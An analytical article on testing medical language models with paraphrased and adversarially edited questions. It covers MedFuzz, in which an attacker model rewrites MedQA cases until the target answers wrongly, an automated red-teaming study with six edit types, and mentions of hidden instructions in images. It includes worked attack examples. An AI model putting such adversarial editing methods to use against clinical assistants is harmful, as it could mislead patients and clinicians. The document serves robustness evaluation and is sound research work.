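The figure for the negation-adjacent group may be too high, because some rewordings may reverse the right answer. If "Is there X?" becomes "Can X be ruled out?", a model that answers both correctly appears to flip. The first version of the benchmark removed such pairs by searching for phrases like "rule out" and "absent", but this can miss reversals worded in other ways, so some of the original flips in this group may have been reasonable answers. The published examples, such as changing "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", contain no negation and clearly keep the meaning. For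 a later version, a language model judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and 16,714 negation rewordings passed.

Some instability remains after the stricter check. On its leaderboard, saillab, the University of New Haven group that maintains the benchmark, reports that a single paraphrase changes MedGemma 4B's answer 8.3% of the time on MIMIC-CXR and 13.4% on PadChest. A low rate can be misleading. MedGemma 1.5 4B changed its answer on only 0.8% of the pairs from a Vietnamese collection, but it had answered yes to more than 98% of the original questions.

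### Is a collapsed lung a pneumothorax?

Sadanandan and Behzadan open with a model that answers "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" They call the two questions identical in clinical meaning, but "collapsed lung" can refer to two conditions. It is the everyday name for a pneumothorax, and doctors also use "collapse" for atelectasis, in which the lung shrinks without air escaping around it, for example because mucus blocks an airway. If the X-ray shows atelectasis and no pneumothorax, both answers are right.

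The examples use "collapse" for two different conditions. One real flip comes from replacing "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another from replacing "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". The conditions can need different treatment. A doctor may have to drain the air from a pneumothorax with a tube, which wouldn't clear a blocked airway that had caused atelectasis. Testers could use "air between the lung and the chest wall" as a safe synonym for pneumothorax.

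The original filter was unlikely to catch this. It kept pairs of questions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.90, and terms for related lung conditions can easily be that similar. Two people checked 100 pairs to set the threshold. The later filter is better suited to the task. It is a language model, and the group checked its instructions against clinicians' judgements of 1,200 pairs. But the later version of the paper still presents both examples as equivalent, and one of its programs still converts "collapsed lung" to "pneumothorax".

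The ambiguity can account for only part of the results. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips by MedGemma 4B for closer study, and 41 of them concern pneumothorax or atelectasis. Even if all 41 used an ambiguous term, the ambiguity would not explain the other flips, which make up about three quarters of the total.

### Consistent answers without the image

A model can also give consistent answers because it makes little use of the X-ray. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan took about 2,500 questions on whether a finding was present and replaced the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's X-ray. The figures are percentages.

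| Model | Flip rate with the real image | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma 27B had the lowest flip rate but gave the same answer without the image 85% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. Three models are too few to establish one, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern, since it flipped more often than MedGemma 4B and depended less on the image. MedGemma 27B was also the most accurate of the three, at 74.8%. It may often answer "no" by default, which would be right whenever the finding is absent.

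The X-ray image seems to make MedGemma 4B's answers more consistent. With a blank image, the model's flip rate on questions about presence was 44.3%, more than twice the rate with the real image.

### Formal and casual questions

To find out what changes inside MedGemma 4B when a paraphrase flips its answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One of them, number 3818, responds to how formal a question is. Its value was 302–386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and 0–50 for "Does this show X?" The word "evidence" alone doesn't explain the difference, because the value was also high for "Is cardiomegaly present?" (312) and low for "Any evidence of X here?" (68). When the value is high, the model tends to answer no.

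In the 158 flips, they undid only the change in this feature. On average, this recovered 45% of the shift between yes and no, and in 23 cases it restored the original answer. The feature therefore contributes to many flips but rarely accounts for one by itself. The "lung collapse" example goes against the pattern because the more formal question changed the answer from no to yes.

They then tried two remedies on the MIMIC-CXR questions. The first switches the feature off for every question, and the second rewrites each question in the standard form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

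| Method | Flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 |
| Feature switched off | 10.8 | 76.9 |
| Question rewritten | 12.4 | 77.6 |
| Both | 9.2 | 76.1 |

Switching off a different feature of similar strength had almost no effect, so the improvement is specific to this feature. But both remedies reduced accuracy somewhat, and a hospital might not accept more wrong answers to get more consistent ones.

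The rewriting should have lowered the flip rate much further. If every paraphrase of a question had become the same standard question, this model would have given the same answer each time and the rate would have been zero. The remaining 12.4% must come from paraphrases that the program failed to convert or converted to different standard questions. The program recognises only 14 findings and their common synonyms, and it left 12% of the questions unchanged.

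### Newer models on the hardest questions

In August 2026, saillab tested newer models on the 500 hardest questions from each of three collections. A single paraphrase changed the answer 5.7% of the time for Kimi K3, 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5 was no steadier with reasoning on (9.5%) than off (8.4%). Because these were the hardest questions, the rates probably overstate how often the models change their answers on typical X-ray questions. The leaderboard also doesn't report how often answers change when the same wording is repeated, so part of each figure may be ordinary variation between runs.

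## Edits chosen to make a model fail: MedFuzz and dynamic red-teaming

In the X-ray experiments, a model's flip rate rose with the number of paraphrases per question, because each paraphrase was another chance to change the answer. Two experiments on MedQA go much further by using a second language model to search for an edit that turns a right answer into a wrong one. In one of them, a reported 94% of right answers failed.

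### Average-case and worst-case tests

An average-case test applies the same kind of edit to every question and measures how often the model fails. The brand-name swap is an example. A worst-case test tries several edits on each question and counts a failure if any of them works. Let $f_{i,e}$ be 1 if edit $e$ makes the model fail on question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ questions and $E$ edits:

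$$\text{average-case} = \frac{1}{NE}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{e=1}^{E} f_{i,e} \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{e} f_{i,e}$$

Suppose every edit breaks 10% of a model's right answers, independently of the other edits. The average-case failure rate is then 10%. For the same model, a tester who tries five edits on each question finds a worst-case rate of $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, and one who tries twenty finds 88%. An attacker that learns from its failed attempts can raise the rate further.

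A fair comparison of average and worst-case accuracy needs both figures for the same model and questions. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, by Manczak, Lin and colleagues, reports baseline, average and worst-case accuracy in a test that adds follow-up messages to medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 25.5% when the added text looked like material from a document search.

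### How MedFuzz rewrites a question

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it unexpected inputs until something breaks. Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, applied the idea to MedQA. One language model, the attacker, rewrites a question, and another, the target, answers it. GPT-4 was always the attacker, even when the target was also GPT-4. The process has four steps:

1. The target reasons about the original question, rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5, and picks one.
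2. If the target is right, the attacker receives the correct answer, the target's reasoning and its ratings. It writes a plan and then a new version of the question.
3. The target answers the new version with no memory of the old one.
4. If the target is still right, the attacker analyses why the attempt failed and tries again, until the target gets the question wrong or the attempts run out.

Exam questions rest on assumptions that don't hold in a clinic, and MedFuzz violates one of them. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-writes the US licensing exam, doesn't let question writers use stereotypes about patient details such as income or ethnicity to tempt candidates into a wrong answer. A doctor sees such details in every patient and may type them into a chatbot, so MedFuzz's attacker adds them to the question.

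The edits should leave the correct answer unchanged, but the only safeguard applied to every question is an instruction to the attacker not to change that answer or add real medical or statistical evidence for a wrong option. Doctors on the team read ten successful attacks from one run and picked four as case studies. Ness and colleagues give no error rate for the rest.

### The boy with sickle cell disease

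One of the four cases is a six-year-old African American boy with jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain. His blood smear shows elongated, curved cells, and GPT-3.5 at first chose the correct answer, sickle cell disease. The attacker then added that the family had a low income, that the parents used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C is more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. GPT-3.5 switched its answer to "HbC" (haemoglobin C).

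The curved cells still point to sickle cell disease. But the parents' origin is statistical evidence for haemoglobin C, and the instructions forbid adding such evidence. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that the family details make the wrong options more likely. The question also refers to a picture of a haemoglobin electrophoresis, a test that separates the types of haemoglobin and would settle the diagnosis, but GPT-3.5 had only the text.

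Ness and colleagues designed a significance test to check whether a successful attack was just luck. The attacker writes 30 control versions, which keep the sentence structure and length of the added text but change its content. In one, the parents are researchers in a region with more malaria, and they believe in modern medicine instead of herbal remedies. Let $p_0$ be the target's probability of choosing the correct answer to the original question, $p_a$ its probability after the attack and $p_i$ its probability for control version $i$. With $M$ controls, the p-value is the share of controls that move the probability at least as far as the attack did:

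$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|p_i - p_0| \geq |p_a - p_0|\,\bigr]$$

For example, if an attack lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and 3 of the 30 controls shift it by 0.6 or more, the p-value is 0.1.

No control matched the attack on the sickle cell question, so its p-value is below 1/30, or 0.033. The other three cases had p-values of at least 0.1. The sickle cell result is borderline, because a standard correction for testing four cases requires a p-value below 0.0125, which 30 controls are too few to establish. The controls also remove both the stereotypes and the evidence for haemoglobin C, so the test suggests that the content of the added text mattered, but not that the stereotypes in particular did.

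### MedFuzz scores from 2024

Microsoft Research's blog post *MedFuzz* has the fullest results, covering seven models. The last column of the table shows the share of right answers that the attacks made wrong, calculated by dividing the fall in accuracy by the starting accuracy.

| Target | Accuracy before (%) | After one attack (%) | After four attacks (%) | Right answers broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
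| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet | 87.3 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 24 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.9 | 66.4 | 48.4 | 38 |
| BioMistral 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2 | 48.5 | 33.0 | 49 |
| MedLlama3 | 59.0 | 42.7 | 28.8 | 51 |
| Meditron | 47.7 | 29.5 | 13.4 | 72 |

These scores are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all seven. After the attacks, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both scored more than ten points below the human test takers' average of 76.6%, although Microsoft Research describes them as still comparable to human test takers. The human average also comes from ordinary exam questions, not the altered ones.

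Microsoft Research also suggests that accuracy may level off as the attacks continue. That fits most of the models but not GPT-4, whose accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the second round, 3.5 in the third and 6.9 in the fourth.

Some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs, because Ness and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and report no repeat-run baseline.

### Six edits in up to five rounds

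Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They tested 15 models, plus a sixteenth, o3-mini, in the part that uses MedQA. None of the models is newer than June 2025.

For each model tested, the researchers took 100 MedQA questions it had answered correctly. An attacker model then chose from six kinds of edit. The last column comes from the preprint *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which includes the researchers' own ratings of how plausible each edit is in practice.

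| Edit | Correct answer afterwards | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The right option becomes "None of the options are correct" | The new option | Low |
| The question asks what is *not* the best treatment or likeliest cause | All the other options | Low |
| The list of options grows to eight or nine | Same as before | Low |
| The case includes an irrelevant remark | Same as before | Medium |
| The case includes remarks in favour of a wrong option, such as that most colleagues prefer it | Same as before | High |
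| One number becomes impossible, and a new option points this out | The new option | High |

The attacker had up to five rounds per question. In each round, it started again from the original question and took the model's earlier answers into account, combining several edits if simpler ones had failed. It stopped at the first wrong answer.

### What the 94% figure means

The paper describes the 94% figure as the median failure rate across the models in the main text, but as the mean in a figure caption. It is more likely the median, because Pan and colleagues report rates of 86.7% for commercial models and 98% for open ones, and with eight models of each kind, the mean would be about 92%. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

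The results are repeatable. When the researchers ran the whole attack three times, o3 failed on 77.3% of its questions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. But the 94% figure doesn't mean that a small change to a medical question makes a model wrong that often.

One reason is that each model had answered all its starting questions correctly, so edits could only lower its score. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. One published example is the MedQA question about a photograph of a patient's nails, a photograph the models never saw. GPT-4o got it right at first, then failed after the attacker added that the patient's brother liked a song with a rhythm "as steady as a holosystolic murmur". That kind of heart murmur was one of the wrong options. The 100 questions also differed from model to model, so a weak model was tested on questions it found easy.

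The number of attempts matters even more. The most damaging single edit, asking what is *not* the answer, caused failures 60% of the time on average. Trying other edits and combinations raised the failure rate to 94%. If the rounds were independent, a 43% chance of failure in each would be enough to reach 94% after five.

In every attack, the researchers also told the model that more than one option could be correct, whereas the normal MedQA instruction is that only one is. This change alone lowered median accuracy from 86% to 80%, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by more than 35 points each. If the 100 starting questions came from the run with the normal instruction, as the description of the method suggests, some failures were unrelated to the six edits.

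The new instruction also makes the negated question harder, because the model has to list every other option without knowing how many there are, and a partial list counts as wrong. Cocchieri and colleagues told models to pick exactly three incorrect options, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy hardly changed. They tested mostly different models, but the answer format probably explains part of the gap.

Finally, some edits were faulty. Two physicians checked 100 examples of each of three types of edit and accepted 96% of the negated questions, 97% of the impossible numbers and 86% of the longer option lists. Those rates are good for an average-case test, but faulty edits matter more in a search, because it stops at the first apparent failure and a faulty edit is likely to cause one. If 5% of edits were faulty and a model handled all the others perfectly, it would still appear to fail on up to 23% of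 questions after five rounds. The physicians checked single edits, while the later rounds combined several.

Pan and colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores may reflect superficial memorisation. Their results are compatible with that, but also with trouble following unusual instructions. It would help to know how much the two most plausible edits reduced performance, but the paper is inconsistent on this. In the results section, it calls remarks that favour a wrong option highly effective on MedQA, but in the discussion it calls them ineffective.

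### Ten irrelevant sentences per case

One of these edits has much smaller effects when it is not chosen to make a model fail. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, added ten irrelevant sentences to each of 512 MedQA cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the sentences without seeing any answers from the models under test, and a program inserted them at random points. Nine open models then gave a free-text diagnosis for each case. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for six of these models.

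| Model | Original (%) | With ten irrelevant sentences (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.9 | 79.4 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 70.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0 | 57.8 | −3.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7 | 56.3 | −2.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0 | 28.6 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 29.5 | −9.4 |

The drops for GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma 27B were not statistically significant. Cai and colleagues used a test that does not pair the two versions of each case, so it could miss a small real effect. All nine models lost accuracy, by 4.3 points on average.

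In one question, a patient has kidney failure two weeks after doctors put a stent in his heart, because cholesterol has broken loose and blocked small blood vessels. The edited version adds several details, including that he recently chose granite countertops for his kitchen. GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct diagnosis and described the added details as irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B's response cited the silica in granite and gave the diagnosis as a rare complication of scleroderma "due to silica exposure". In another test with the same patient, Pan and colleagues changed his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from 4.2 to an impossible 420 mg/dL. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the answer option that identified the value as impossible.

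The content of the added sentences seems to matter more than their length. Llama's accuracy stayed at 39.0% when Cai and colleagues replaced every character of the added sentences with a space, but a single irrelevant sentence lowered it to 35.4%. The spaces are an imperfect control for length, because models usually process a long run of them as only a few tokens.

They also rewrote the cases as informal clinical speech, with fillers such as "uh" and "you know". The change in accuracy ranged from −3.6 to +1.3 points, close to what other testers found for paraphrases.

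Cai and colleagues had a clinician check the added sentences for 51 of the cases, and the clinician found none that should affect the diagnosis. They criticise MedFuzz for lacking such a check, and the sickle cell example supports their concern that repeatedly changing a case until the model fails may also change the medical facts.

### How many tests resemble clinical practice

In a review by physicians, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found 33 studies up to September 2025 that tested whether medical language models cope with changed or misleading inputs. They asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly pose such a question in routine work. The answer was yes for 11 studies, no for 19 and mixed for 3.

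In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, including MedFuzz and the preprint by Pan and colleagues, the main problem was an intent to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right. Another three used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as notes with key words masked out, and one swapped the patient's gender.

The one-third share is a rough guide. Each study gets a single label, so the whole red-teaming preprint counts as implausible even though it includes typing errors in laboratory values, which do happen. Two studies of distracting remarks, one of them about small talk with a doctor, count as deceptive even though patients do mention irrelevant things. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that less than a fifth of the words in medical conversations are medically significant. The 11 plausible studies include one by the reviewers. The 33 studies also leave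 out the brand-name swap and the test by Bedi and colleagues that replaced the right option, so the share doesn't describe the whole field.

Chang and colleagues argue that worst-case tests measure something different from plausible ones, not that they should be rejected. They also argue that the evidence so far is too weak to support conclusions about using these models in clinics.

### From failure rates to safety claims

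How often a model would give wrong answers in use depends on how common each kind of input is, as well as on how badly the model handles it. With $P(e)$ for the share of cases that contain input of kind $e$:

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_{e} P(e)\,P(\text{failure} \mid e)$$

Suppose one case in 1,000 contains an impossible number, and a model fails on 80% of these. Suppose also that half of all cases contain an irrelevant remark, which makes the model fail on 2% of them. The impossible numbers then cause 0.8 failures per 1,000 cases and the remarks cause 10. A worst-case test would draw attention to the impossible numbers, although the remarks cause more failures. Neither MedFuzz nor the red-teaming study estimates $P(e)$, so their results can't show how often a real patient would get a wrong answer.

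A low worst-case rate wouldn't prove that a model is safe either, because it would show only that one attacker, with a limited set of edits and attempts, found few failures. Ness and colleagues warn that nobody should use MedFuzz to prove a model safe, fair or reliable for a clinical purpose. Pan and colleagues are more ambitious and want every model update to trigger an automatic attack. They acknowledge that developers could train models to withstand the six edits, as happened with CheckList's published tests.

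Worst-case tests are still worthwhile because average-case tests easily miss rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 typical questions, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million questions. A search can find such errors with far fewer questions. In the red-teaming study, it cost only about $8 to $12 per 100 MedQA questions. It also writes new edits each time, so a model can't simply memorise them.

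Models can also face real attackers. Someone outside the clinic might plant hidden instructions in medical images, although Chang and colleagues class these as implausible because they wouldn't arise in ordinary clinical work. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up misleading text that anyone could have written.

A tester can use a search to find a failure and an average-case test to measure how much it matters. For example, if a search shows that a model overlooks a creatinine of 420 mg/dL, the tester can add typing errors to ordinary cases at the rate found in real records and count how often the answer changes.
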